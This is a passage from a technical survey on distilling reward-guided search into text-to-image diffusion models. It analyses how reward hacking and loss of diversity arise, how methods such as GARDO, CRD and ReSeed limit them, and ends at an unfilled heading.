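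The confidence interval for the ratio comes from resampling the prompts. Each repetition draws a random set of prompts with replacement, calculates $B$, $S$ and $D$ on that same set, and computes the ratio from the unrounded values. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. If $S-B$ is close to zero in many repetitions, the ratio is unstable, and the evaluation should report the two differences instead. The interval covers the choice of prompts but not the variation between training runs, so the evaluation should include at least three students trained from different seeds.

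The report should also give the compute used, including training and scoring. In Bhatnagar's measurements, best-of-16 took 28.7 seconds per prompt, and generating one image with the tuned model took 1.75 seconds. At that rate, it takes about 134,000 prompts to recover every 1,000 GPU-hours of training. A distilled model that keeps only half of the search gain may still be the better choice for a busy service, but searching would use less compute for a few thousand images.

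## Whether distillation makes reward hacking worse

A student that keeps the full gain from search also keeps any part of that gain that came from errors in the reward. Search can exploit those errors without any training, but training on its results might make the problem worse by copying the errors into every later image or amplifying them over repeated rounds. A few-step student might also drift more easily toward images that the reward overrates.

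In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) give a strict definition of hacking: a reward is hackable if a model that maximises it can have lower true quality than the original model. Overstatement is a milder fault, in which the images improve but by less than the score indicates.

### How best-of-n divides its gain between quality and error

Suppose the reward is $r = q + e$, where $q$ is true quality and $e$ is an independent error. Both follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$. Best-of-n depends only on $r$, so the winner's expected quality is the average quality of all images with that reward:

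$$\mathbb{E}[q\,|\,r] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,r$$

Let $m_n$ be the average maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, which is 1.03 for $n = 4$. The gain then divides into

$$\text{quality: } \frac{m_n\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}} \qquad \text{error: } \frac{m_n\sigma_e^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, best-of-4 raises the average reward by 1.46, of which 0.73 is quality and 0.73 is error. If the error's standard deviation is 0.5, the reward rises by 1.15, of which 0.92 is quality. A student that perfectly reproduces the best-of-4 distribution has the same split. Further rounds preserve it, because selection changes how often each reward occurs but not the average quality of samples with that reward. The reward overstates the improvement, but average quality never falls, regardless of the number of rounds.

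The split gets worse when the candidates barely differ in quality, because most of the variation in reward is then error. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025) show an example in *DiffExp*, where they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike", using the policy-gradient method DDPO with ImageReward as the reward. None of the training samples contained a bicycle, so the model changed the style of its images without matching the prompt any better. More varied training samples solved the problem. If no candidate contained a bicycle, best-of-n could also select only on style.

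Quality can fall only if some of the images with the highest rewards are bad. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, but one image in 100 also has a defect that lowers its quality by 2 and gives it a higher reward than any image without the defect. The reward otherwise ranks images correctly. Suppose also that copying is perfect in every round shown in the table.

| Search on the base model | Equivalent rounds of best-of-4 | Winners with the defect | Average quality of the winner |
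|---|---|---|---|
| one sample | 0 | 1% | −0.02 |
| best of 4 | 1 | 4% | 0.91 |
| best of 16 | 2 | 15% | 1.21 |
| best of 64 | 3 | 47% | 0.37 |
| best of 256 | 4 | 92% | −1.02 |

The reward rises in every row, while quality peaks after two rounds and ends far below the base model's. A single best-of-256 search does equally badly, so distillation is not the cause in this example. But four rounds need only 16 candidates per training image instead of 256, so it takes much less compute to reach the point where the reward stops tracking quality.

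### What one round copies

Reward models overrate defective images. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of generated images, each pairing a clean image with one that people had marked as containing artefacts. ImageReward scored the clean image higher in 66% of pairs, HPS in 53% and the aesthetic score in 42%. A search that used the aesthetic score to choose from these pairs would usually select the defective image, and its student would learn from that choice.

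They also tuned Janus-Pro, an autoregressive image generator, with HPS as the reward, and had GPT-4o judge the images. Realism rose from 0.355 to 0.452 for the 1-billion-parameter version. For the 7-billion version, realism fell from 0.547 to 0.475 while the aesthetic rating rose from 0.553 to 0.653. Perhaps the larger model had less room for the improvements HPS can detect, so more of its gain came from errors in HPS. Adding a reward that detects artefacts raised the larger model's realism to 0.661. Because this experiment applied reward tuning to a different kind of generator, it shows flaws in the rewards but not how a model distilled from search would behave.

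A single round of distillation limits the damage in several ways. In best-of-n, no defect can become more than $n$ times as common as before. Fine-tuning on the kept images approximately minimises forward KL and uses no reward gradient, so the loss doesn't push the student toward images that score higher than its training data. The student also copies imperfectly, which usually weakens the whole tilt toward high-reward images. But this may weaken defects less than real improvements, because a colour cast is probably easier to learn than the correct position of an object.

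Search that follows the reward's gradient protects less against reward hacking than best-of-n does, because it can produce high-scoring images that the base model would almost never make. A student trained on these images learns faults that best-of-n would not have found. Freezing the generator limits this problem. In *Noise Hypernetworks*, direct LoRA tuning of the generator produced artefacts that the noise refiner largely avoided.

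### How repeated rounds can amplify errors

When selection and distillation are repeated, selection favours images that the reward overrates, and the next model generates more of them. If that model also becomes the reference for the KL penalty, the penalty discourages these images less. In the example above, a model that puts the defect in every image has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the base model, but only 0.75 nats from a reference that puts it in 47% of images.

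Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, attribute reward hacking in online training to this moving reference. They derive the same accumulating tilt described earlier for unanchored loops. Making the reference a slow average of recent weights delays the accumulation but doesn't prevent it. An anchor to the original model keeps the full 4.6-nat penalty.

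In practice, distillation doesn't always make reward hacking worse. After DAV's 100 rounds of search and training, the held-out ImageReward score was about the same as the base model's. There are few such measurements for other loops that distil search, so the next two methods provide indirect evidence. Both are reward-tuning methods that generate a group of images for each prompt and make those with above-average rewards more likely, which resembles a loop of selection and training.

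### Centered Reward Distillation

Despite its name, Centered Reward Distillation (CRD), the method of Zhu and colleagues, does not distil a search or a teacher's images. It trains the model so that its probabilities reflect the reward. As the first section showed, the reward equals the log-ratio between the tilted distribution and the reference, multiplied by the penalty strength (here $\beta$), plus a term containing $\log Z$. That term is intractable but is the same for every image made from one prompt. The program generates 24 images per prompt and subtracts a weighted group average from both sides, which removes that term. It estimates the log-ratio from denoising errors:

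$$\hat R(x) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|v_\theta(x_t)-v\|^2 - \|v_{\text{ref}}(x_t)-v\|^2\big]$$

Here $v$ is the true velocity for the noisy image $x_t$. If the current model predicts $v$ better than the reference does, it gives the image more probability than the reference does. Training makes the differences in $\hat R$ within each group match the differences in reward. This target is finite for a fixed reference, but each update to the reference moves it further.

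Three measures control the drift:

- The reference changes more slowly than the model that generates the training images. If it caught up with the current model, the log-ratio would vanish and training would become unstable.
- A penalty keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model with guidance at a scale of 4.5. The tuned model samples without guidance, so this penalty on its own would be ordinary guidance distillation.
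- The program multiplies the penalty by the image's reward, scaled from 0 to 1. Bad images can change freely, while images that already score well stay closer to the original model.

Zhu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's object detector and, separately, on the accuracy of text in images. They measured held-out scores on DrawBench prompts. DiffusionNFT, one of the baselines, also trains with a moving reference.

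| Training reward | Method | Score on that reward | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | original model | 0.63 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 0.279 |
| | Flow-GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 0.44 | 21.16 | not reported |
| | Flow-GRPO, KL penalty | 0.95 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 0.274 |
| | DiffusionNFT | 0.92 | 0.63 | 22.07 | 0.253 |
| | CRD | 0.93 | 0.98 | 22.48 | 0.284 |
| Text accuracy | original model | 0.59 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 0.279 |
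| | Flow-GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 0.58 | 21.79 | not reported |
| | Flow-GRPO, KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 0.282 |
| | DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | −0.81 | 20.53 | 0.196 |
| | CRD | 0.92 | 0.87 | 22.40 | 0.281 |

The Flow-GRPO rows show the value of an anchor most clearly, because the reward is nearly equal with and without the KL penalty while the held-out scores differ widely. CRD does about as well as Flow-GRPO with the penalty, so its main advantage is the faster training that Zhu and colleagues report. The comparison with DiffusionNFT on text is less even because DiffusionNFT reached a higher reward, but the paper reports DiffusionNFT's results from an early checkpoint, before its hacking became more severe.

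In an ablation on text accuracy, a faster-moving reference sped up learning, but the model eventually produced plain text on flat backgrounds. Those images scored well on the reward but left out the rest of the prompt.

### GARDO

He and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach to the reference model. They argue that a fixed reference increasingly holds back a model that has improved beyond it, so their method, GARDO, resets the reference to the current model at least every 100 updates. To limit hacking, GARDO applies the KL penalty only to images with suspicious rewards.

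Let $w$ be the share of the batch that an image outscores. Its uncertainty is

$$U = w_{\text{training reward}} - \tfrac12\,(w_{\text{aesthetic}} + w_{\text{ImageReward}})$$

An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 20% and 30% on the other two has $U = 0.70$. At the start, the program penalises the 10% of images with the highest $U$. It adjusts this share as the average uncertainty rises or falls.

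GARDO also changes the advantage, the number that controls how strongly training promotes an image. If an image's reward is above average, GARDO multiplies its advantage by its distance to the most similar image in the group, measured with DINO features, so high-reward images that differ from the others count for more. Below-average images don't get this bonus, so training doesn't favor images just for being strange.

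A third change is to stop dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If 24 images all score between 0.500 and 0.501, that division turns meaningless differences into full-sized updates. Best-of-n has a similar weakness because it depends only on ranks.

The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 updates with GenEval as the reward. GARDO builds on GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm.

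| Method | GenEval | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv3 | Same-prompt diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 28.4 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 22.50 | 28.7 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity weighting | 0.95 | 22.10 | 28.6 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

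The table omits ImageReward and the aesthetic score because GARDO uses them to choose which images to penalise, so they are not fully held out. On the other measures, GARDO clearly hacks less than unpenalised GRPO at the same reward. It still scores slightly below the original model on PickScore and HPSv3, so some hacking probably remains. The model with a KL penalty on every image scores higher on both, but its reward is much lower.

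Some of the gain is real. After training with GARDO on prompts for one to nine objects, the model drew exactly ten objects 38% of the time, compared with 28% for unpenalised GRPO and 1% for the original model.

Longer training gives the most direct evidence of amplification. With text accuracy as the reward, continuing GARDO from 600 to 1,400 updates raised accuracy from 0.92 to 0.96 but lowered HPSv3 from 9.75 to 9.51 and PickScore from 22.41 to 22.31. Both scores fell more steeply for DiffusionNFT with an ordinary KL penalty. Between 400 and 1,200 updates, its GenEval score rose from 0.72 to 0.90, while HPSv3 fell from 11.51 to 10.04 and PickScore from 22.54 to 21.96. Its final HPSv3 was still above the original model's 9.70, so comparing only the final checkpoint with the original model would have missed the decline.

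### ReDiF

*ReDiF* distils a long sampling run, rather than a reward search, into a few steps. The student makes an image in five or eight steps, and the teacher makes one from the same noise using its full number of steps. The reward is the similarity between the two images, measured with frozen image encoders, either CLIP alone or four networks together. A policy-gradient method trains a rank-4 LoRA on this reward.

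This is an unusually safe reward, because a perfect copy of the teacher's image would maximise it. It can still fail, because an encoder discards most of the information in an image. For a small change $\delta$ and the encoder's matrix of derivatives $J$,

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J\delta$$

so any change with $J\delta = 0$ leaves the score almost unaffected. An encoder that turns the 786,432 pixel values of a 512 by 512 image into 1,000 numbers allows such changes in more than 99% of directions. Once the student matches the teacher in the directions the encoder measures, further training can alter the others at little cost. Using several encoders leaves fewer directions unmeasured.

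For Stable Diffusion 1.5, most of the reward improvement came in the first ten epochs, and the reported runs stopped at 20. When *ReDiF* continued one run to 50 epochs, image quality held for a few epochs and then declined. Structured artefacts had appeared by epoch 35, after only about 560 training images at 16 per epoch.

The paper says the reward keeps rising after quality levels off, but its published curves mostly show the reward levelling off at a high value. In those 20-epoch runs, the encoder-based rewards peaked between epochs 12 and 17. Either way, monitoring the reward would not have revealed the later artefacts.

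*ReDiF* also reports that hacking starts sooner at larger scales and resolutions. It compares 64 by 64 ImageNet images with 512 by 512 images from Stable Diffusion. But only the ImageNet run had a KL penalty toward the teacher, which could also explain the difference. The two runs also used different teachers, guidance settings and numbers of steps.

In two further comparisons, training through the reward's gradient gave a worse FID on ImageNet than the policy-gradient method. The scores were 19.76 and 18.60 with the same four-encoder reward, and 21.72 and 18.84 with CLIP alone. This fits the idea that training through the gradient exploits a reward's weaknesses faster, although the gradient method also used a shortened backward pass and no randomness during sampling.

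Restricting how the weights can change seems to help too. With a loose limit on the size of each update, the LoRA student scored 20.01 and the fully fine-tuned student scored 29.78. One of the two full fine-tuning runs also lost much of its variety.

### Whether few-step students resist less

In *Flash-DMD*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that the reward hacking they see in few-step models arises because earlier methods apply the reward to clean images. The reward's gradient then reaches only the low-noise steps, which control colour and texture, so the model learns superficial features that raise the score. Their examples are Hyper-SD, which used ImageReward and produces overexposed images that look like oil paintings, and PSO, which used PickScore and produces overly smooth images.

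Penalties are also harder to apply. *Noise Hypernetworks* points out that distilled generators often lack the step-by-step structure on which standard control methods depend.

Flash-DMD applies the reward at high noise levels instead, using a reward model that can score noisy latents. It also alternates reward updates with ordinary distillation updates. Chen and colleagues varied the ratio of the two while training a four-step SDXL student for 2,000 updates:

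| Reward updates per distillation update | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| before reward training | 0.951 | 0.2322 | 0.2960 |
| 1 | 0.914 | 0.2330 | 0.2945 |
| 2 | 0.932 | 0.2329 | 0.2942 |
| 5 | 0.981 | 0.2345 | 0.2904 |
| 10 | 0.964 | 0.2344 | 0.2874 |
| reward updates only | 0.980 | 0.2345 | 0.2882 |

HPSv2 falls steadily as the number of reward updates per distillation update grows from one to ten, which suggests that the distillation loss limits reward hacking. But ImageReward and PickScore mostly rise, and all the differences are small. The test of the mechanism also gave mixed results. Applying the reward only at high noise gave better results on those two scores than applying it at all noise levels, but a worse HPSv2.

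DMDR collapsed when training dropped the distillation loss, which is stronger evidence that few-step students need an anchor. Jacq and colleagues similarly describe Reward-Instruct, which has no full distillation loss, as sensitive to how expressive its reward is. None of this shows that few-step students are more prone to reward hacking than their teachers. Showing that would require tuning both to the same reward with equally strong anchors and comparing their images.

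Some few-step methods also replace the reward with a learned approximation, which can introduce further errors. *DualHeads* refits its approximation to actual reward scores throughout training, while a second classifier keeps the images close to a set of reference samples. Refitting corrects errors in the approximation but not in the original reward.

### Detecting hacking round by round

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that early stopping avoids the collapse without removing its cause. Stopping at the right time still matters, and a developer can look for hacking in each round as follows:

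1. Test the reward before training. Collect about 200 pairs of clean and defective images from the base model, as Hong and colleagues did. If the reward ranks the clean image higher only about half the time, add a check for artefacts or choose another reward.
2. Fix a set of prompts that training never uses, with several starting noises for each. Generate the same images after every round with the same sampler settings, including a set from the original model. Only the weights then differ between rounds.
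3. Score each set with the training reward and with at least two held-out measures of different kinds. A score that filters the training data or controls a penalty does not count as held out.
4. Plot the held-out scores against the training reward instead of the round number. This makes a slow run and a fast one comparable and shows where further reward stops bringing further quality.
5. Inspect the images whose ranks disagree most. GARDO's uncertainty formula can find them, using the held-out scores in place of its two auxiliary rewards. Also look at some images chosen at random, since all the scores may miss the same fault.
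6. Ask people to compare images from the new round with those from the previous round and from the original model, without knowing which is which. An 80% chance of detecting a 60% preference takes about 200 independent votes, while a 55% preference takes about 780.
7. Return to the previous checkpoint if people prefer it, even if every automatic score has risen. Then look for the fault in the selected training images and change the reward or the filter before continuing.

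The final evaluation needs new prompts, because choosing a checkpoint by its held-out scores is also a form of selection. *ReDiF* uses one set of images to choose the training length and another for the reported results.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies uses human judges to compare images from search and from its distilled copy at equal reward or equal KL divergence from the base model. Comparisons at equal computation or after a fixed number of rounds don't isolate the effect of distillation, because the model with the higher reward has also had more opportunity to exploit the reward.

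The DAV experiments come closest to comparing a distilled model with search at equal reward. Without search, the anchored DAV-KL model nearly matched the aesthetic score of DAS search on the original model and slightly exceeded its ImageReward. This shows no sign that distillation made hacking worse. But DAV-KL learned from a different search method than DAS, and the check for hacking used ImageReward rather than human ratings.

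Bhatnagar's test did use human labellers, and the tuned model's lead over search was smaller in their ratings than in the object detector's scores. But that model was trained with policy gradients instead of on search results, and the labellers judged only whether the image matched the prompt. Zhu and colleagues also plot best-of-n results for the original model and conclude that tuning can match or exceed them, but only on GenEval, the reward used in training.

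The experiment would not be hard to run. A developer could distil best-of-4 for several rounds, measure the average reward after each, and find the $n$ at which best-of-n on the original model gives the same average for the same prompts. People would then compare the two sets of images. If they had no preference, any hacking would come from the strength of the optimisation, and the remedy would be a weaker tilt. If they preferred the best-of-n images, the training itself would be adding faults, and better copying or a stronger anchor would help more than a weaker tilt.

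## How diversity is lost when guidance and reward are trained in, and how to restore it

A model can lose variety even when its reward has no errors to exploit. Each image may look good, but the images for a prompt can become so similar that users have little reason to generate a second one. Guidance, distribution matching and reward selection can all cause this, but each removes different images from the model's output.

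### Guidance favours common kinds of image

Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-Wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, study prompts whose images fall into several kinds. They model each kind as a bell curve, follow deterministic sampling from noise to image, and find three stages:

1. At high noise, the kinds are not yet distinct. Guidance pulls every sample toward a point $\omega$ times as far out as the average of the kinds, weighted by how common they are.
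2. At medium noise, each sample settles into one kind. Guidance speeds this up but doesn't close off the rarer kinds. Few samples reach them, though, because the earlier pull has moved most samples away.
3. At low noise, guidance draws samples of the same kind closer together, so small differences between them disappear.

Suppose each image is a single number, the average over all images is 0, and a prompt's images are of two kinds, 30% at −1 and 70% at +1. The prompt's images then average 0.4, so at $\omega = 5$ guidance early in sampling pulls toward 5 × 0.4 = 2, past even the common kind. If the two kinds were equally common, the average would be 0 and guidance would favour neither. In this model, guidance mainly risks losing the rarer kinds.

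Jin and colleagues illustrate the effects of early and late guidance with one prompt each. For a prompt describing a clean bathroom, strong early guidance gave similar layouts, while weak early guidance gave more varied ones. For a prompt describing a futuristic city, they started from identical noise and added small random changes partway through. When guidance stayed weak to the end, the results differed by a mean squared error of 0.0103. Strengthening the late guidance reduced this to 0.0025.

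Their larger test supports weakening guidance at both the start and end of sampling. At $\omega = 9$ and 10 evaluations per image, switching from constant guidance to a weak–strong–weak schedule raised the diversity score from 1.081 to 1.223 and ImageReward from 0.22 to 0.93. But raising the constant scale from 3 to 9 did not lower the diversity score, which went from 1.066 to 1.081 while ImageReward fell from 0.89 to 0.22. Strong guidance damages images when there are so few steps, and this damage may have inflated the diversity score.

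### Distribution matching can drop rare kinds

Suppose a DMD student reproduces its teacher perfectly, except that it never makes one kind of image, which accounts for a share $s$ of the teacher's output. The reverse KL divergence is then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = -\log(1-s)$$

The penalty for dropping half of the teacher's images is 0.69 nats, as in the two-peak example of the first section, but it is only 0.11 for dropping a tenth and 0.01 for dropping a hundredth. A student with limited capacity can easily offset such a small penalty by drawing the remaining kinds of image better. The missing kind is also hard to recover, because DMD compares scores only at noisy versions of the student's own images.

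*Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures diversity as one minus the average cosine similarity between the DINO features of images generated from the same prompt. On one set of prompts, diversity fell from 0.240 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to 0.137 for its four-step DMD student, and from 0.219 for SDXL to 0.109 for its student.

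The teachers in this comparison sampled with guidance, so the drop is in addition to any diversity that guidance had already removed. Part of the drop may also come from guided scores at high noise, as in the earlier variance example.

### Reward selection can remove whole kinds

Guidance and distribution matching mostly threaten rare kinds, but reward selection can remove a common one. Suppose that half of a model's images for "a dog" are close-ups and half show the whole body, and that the reward always scores close-ups higher, if only by 0.01. In best-of-4, a full-body image wins only when all four candidates are full-body:

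$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{16}$$

If the model learns this distribution perfectly, a second round leaves $(1/16)^4$, or about one image in 65,000.

Best-of-n uses only ranks, so the small size of the score difference does not reduce this effect. With exponential weighting at $\alpha = 0.1$, the same difference would leave 47.5% of the images as full-body images.

Overlap between the rewards also slows the loss of diversity. If a close-up outscores a full-body image in only 60% of random pairs, and the rewards for both kinds follow bell curves of equal width, full-body images make up about 41% after one round of best-of-4 and 35% after two. The rewards for real kinds of image usually overlap like this, so measured losses are milder than the worst case. For example, DAV's diversity score fell by less than a fifth over 100 rounds.

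Keeping more images per prompt does not preserve a kind of image that always scores lower. About 50 of every 100 candidates are close-ups, so the top 10, or even the top 25, will almost never include anything else. GARDO's diversity bonus wouldn't help either, since it applies only to images with above-average rewards. A developer could instead group the candidates by DINO features and keep the best image in each group. The average reward would be lower, but both kinds would stay in the training data.

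### Why the loss matters more once it is in the weights

Users can undo any of this loss of diversity when guidance and search are applied only at sampling time. They can lower the guidance scale, turn off the search, or look at all four candidates instead of only the selected one. In the dog example, turning off the search brings full-body images back to 50%. After two rounds of training, however, a user would have to generate about 65,000 images to expect one full-body image. Anyone who distils the trained model, or trains another model on its images, passes on the loss of diversity.

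Few-step students seem able to produce what is missing from their default outputs when users ask for it. Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, trained small adapters on SDXL, each adjusting one attribute, such as age, and attached them to four few-step versions without retraining. The age adapter changed the CLIP score by 20% on SDXL and by 18% to 27% on the students. The Lego-style adapter changed it by 32% on SDXL and by 26% to 30% on the students. Distillation had therefore changed the students' default outputs more than their range of possible outputs. But users can only ask for something if they notice it is missing, and this experiment did not include models trained on selected images.

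### Most of the loss occurs in the first step

Gandikota and Bau also looked for the point where few-step students lose variety. They used DreamSim, a distance modelled on human judgements of similarity, to compare the clean-image estimate at each step with the finished image. The students had largely fixed the composition after one step, while SDXL needed about 30% of its steps to get equally close to the finished image.

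Running SDXL for the first step and a student for the remaining three gave an FID of 10.79 on COCO captions, compared with 15.52 for the student alone and 12.74 for SDXL at 50 steps. The combination reportedly also produced more variety than SDXL.

*A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* tests the first step more strictly on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The 28-step teacher scored 0.269 on DINO diversity, and its four-step DMD student scored 0.214. Replacing only the student's first step with the seven teacher steps that cover the same noise range raised diversity to 0.312, with increases for 98 of 100 prompts. Replacing further steps added little. The student's last three steps can therefore still produce varied images when they start from varied latents. Since 0.312 is above the teacher's score, some of this variation must go beyond what the teacher would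 have produced.

### ReSeed: repairing the first step with a small adapter

Running the teacher for every image takes a lot of compute, so the same paper trains an adapter, ReSeed, to imitate the first part of the teacher's sampling. The student stays frozen, and ReSeed adds a learned constant vector to the output of each transformer block during the first step only. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, ReSeed has 72,192 trainable parameters, or 0.004% of the student's parameter count.

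In training, the teacher and the student start from the same noise $z$ at time $t_0$. The teacher takes several small steps to reach $x_{t_1}$, and the student learns to predict the average velocity over them:

$$\bar v = \frac{x_{t_1} - z}{t_1 - t_0}$$

This loss compares one image at a time, but it also controls how the images differ from each other. Let $e$ and $e'$ be the student's errors at $t_1$ for two independent noises and the same prompt. Their difference measures how far the student's response to a change of noise departs from the teacher's, and

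$$\mathbb{E}\|e-e'\|^2 = 2\big(\mathbb{E}\|e\|^2 - \|\mathbb{E}\,e\|^2\big) \le 2\,\mathbb{E}\|e\|^2$$

Reducing the ordinary error therefore lowers an upper bound on the error in the differences. During training, the error in the differences fell by a factor of 2.7 while DINO diversity rose from 0.213 to 0.290.

ReSeed can restore variety by adding constants inside the network, where the later nonlinear layers turn them into a different change for each noise sample. A constant added to the network's final output would shift every image in the same way. The values have to be learned, since random constants left diversity at 0.219.

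The next table compares ReSeed with two methods that change the distillation itself, GAD and DP-DMD. The ReSeed paper trained all the students.

| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | DINO diversity | CLIPScore | HPSv2.1 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 28 steps | 0.269 | 0.353 | 0.290 | 32.2 |
| DMD student, 4 steps | 0.214 | 0.344 | 0.309 | 37.4 |
| GAD student | 0.232 (one training run) | 0.340 | 0.305 | 35.8 |
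| DP-DMD student | 0.282 | 0.328 | 0.281 | 43.3 |
| DMD student with ReSeed | 0.294 | 0.340 | 0.305 | 33.5 |

ReSeed lowered HPSv2.1 by 1.5% and PickScore by 0.7%. The drop in CLIPScore is a greater concern than the drop in HPSv2.1, because the student already followed prompts less well than its teacher, while its HPSv2.1 score is still above the teacher's. The side effects vary between models. On a four-step student of FLUX.1-dev, ReSeed recovered 90% of the lost DINO diversity and slightly raised CLIPScore. On a video model, it recovered 56%, but the measured amount of motion fell from 0.531 to 0.329.

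Developers can also scale the adapter without retraining, which gives users back a control that distillation had removed. Raising the adapter from half strength to one and a half times full strength increased the Stable Diffusion 3 Medium student's DINO diversity from 0.255 to 0.319 and lowered its HPSv2.1 score from 0.308 to 0.298.

### What the guidance ablation tests

Raising the teacher's guidance scale in ReSeed's training target gave the trade-off mentioned earlier between diversity and prompt agreement:

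| Guidance scale of the adapter's target | DINO diversity | CLIPScore | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.338 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.306 | 0.340 | 0.301 |
| 5 | 0.299 | 0.341 | 0.302 |
| 7 | 0.295 | 0.340 | 0.303 |
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.341 | 0.303 |

The rows differ only in the adapter's target. They all use the same student, distilled at a guidance scale of 7, so the table doesn't show how guidance in the original distillation affects diversity.

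The test may understate the effect even for the adapter. In the paper's standard setup, the teacher uses no guidance above $t = 0.96$. If the ablation kept that rule, the guidance scale affected only three of the seven teacher steps that make up the target.

### Other repairs and their costs

DP-DMD, the method of Wu and colleagues, preserves diversity during distillation. It trains the student's first step toward the point the teacher reaches after 5 of its 30 steps, and trains the other steps with ordinary DMD. It also blocks DMD's gradient from reaching the first step. Without that block, the images quickly became less varied.

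On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DP-DMD raised DINO diversity from 0.137 to 0.179, recovering 41% of the lost diversity, while ImageReward fell from 1.19 to 1.14. On SDXL, it recovered 58%, and ImageReward rose from 0.95 to 1.01. Quality was much worse in the ReSeed paper's version on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, where FID rose from 37.4 to 43.3, which suggests that the method needs tuning for each model.

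GAD trains the student to respond to small changes in the starting noise as the teacher does. *Four-Step Text-Bearing Image Generation via Distillation with Local Response Regularization* (2026) describes this as aligning the directional responses of the two models. In the ReSeed paper's comparison, GAD recovered about a third of the lost DINO diversity with little loss in preference scores. Adding ReSeed to a GAD student raised diversity from 0.232 to 0.303, so the two methods are partly complementary.

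Using the base model for the first step needs no training, but both models have to be available. *STRIDE* (Yadav, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its four-step Turbo version. Together the models took 56 GB of graphics memory instead of 28 GB. That exceeded the card's 40 GB, and moving data in and out of it raised the time per image from about 1.2 to 10.5 seconds. The HPSv2 preference score also fell, from 0.290 to 0.276. Gandikota and Bau reported no slowdown with the smaller SDXL.

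One-step generators have no later steps to leave unchanged, so Yadav and colleagues perturb the network during its single pass. STRIDE adds a random pattern of broad patches to the features in the early layers. It first projects the pattern onto the directions in which the current image's features vary most, since the network tends to correct other changes as errors. The table gives results for FLUX.1-schnell in one step, on COCO captions:

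| Method | Same-prompt similarity (lower is more varied) | CLIPScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.738 | 26.69 | 0.293 |
| Noise added to the encoded prompt (CADS) | 0.659 | 26.44 | 0.291 |
| Broad patches added to the starting noise | 0.661 | 26.11 | 0.288 |
| STRIDE without the projection | 0.762 | 28.05 | 0.276 |
| STRIDE | 0.683 | 27.66 | 0.283 |

Without the projection, the images became more alike. Yadav and colleagues conclude that STRIDE offers the best trade-off, but this depends on measuring quality with CLIPScore, because CADS did better than STRIDE on both variety and HPSv2. On the four-step Turbo model, however, CADS ruined the images, while STRIDE reduced similarity from 0.771 to 0.725 with almost no change in either quality score.

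In a study, 119 people judged STRIDE's image sets more varied in 67.9% of 1,370 comparisons. The study did not measure quality. STRIDE can leave fine-grained artefacts at high strength, and its faster setting adds 29% to the time per image.

A noise refiner can also be trained for variety instead of reward. *TWIST* (Baghayi-Nejad, Kim and Ye, 2026) trains a small network to change the broad patterns in the starting noise so that a frozen student's images vary in the same ways and by the same amounts as the teacher's. On SDXL-Turbo, it matched the diversity of a method that optimises the noise for each image, using less than a quarter of the sampling compute. As with other refiners, the frozen student limits the diversity it can restore.

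### Is narrowing damage or preference?

Some researchers accept the loss of diversity. In *SenseFlow*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added a discriminator built on large pretrained vision models to a DMD student of SDXL. ImageReward rose from 0.932 to 0.974 and HPSv2 from 0.2964 to 0.2995, but FID measured against the teacher's images worsened from 15.0 to 18.6. They attribute this to the discriminator steering the student toward images with the content people prefer and away from less favoured ones. They consider the higher reward scores worth the worse FID for few-step models.

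The argument is reasonable if the missing images were worse, since a user who wants one good picture gains nothing from occasional poor ones. But we can't tell from a higher FID which images are missing, and Ge and colleagues did not measure diversity among images made from the same prompt.

The ReSeed paper measured diversity on the FLUX.1-dev student that Ge and colleagues released. The student's DINO diversity was 0.158, compared with 0.242 for the original model, while its HPSv2.1 score was 0.3128, compared with 0.3033. ReSeed raised diversity to 0.234 and lowered HPSv2.1 only to 0.3118. It thus restored about nine tenths of the lost diversity and kept about nine tenths of the gain in predicted preference. For this model at least, most of the loss in diversity was unnecessary for producing better images.

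Preference scores also rate one image at a time, so they only partly measure the value of variety. Suppose 60% of users want a close-up of the dog and 40% want the whole body. A model that makes only close-ups wins most single-image comparisons, but the other 40% of users never get what they want, however many images they generate. If a model instead makes each kind half the time, 94% of four-image sets include at least one image of the kind a given user prefers. Narrowing the range of images is therefore a loss when people disagree about the missing ones, but harmless when nearly everyone would reject them.

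### Why the measures disagree

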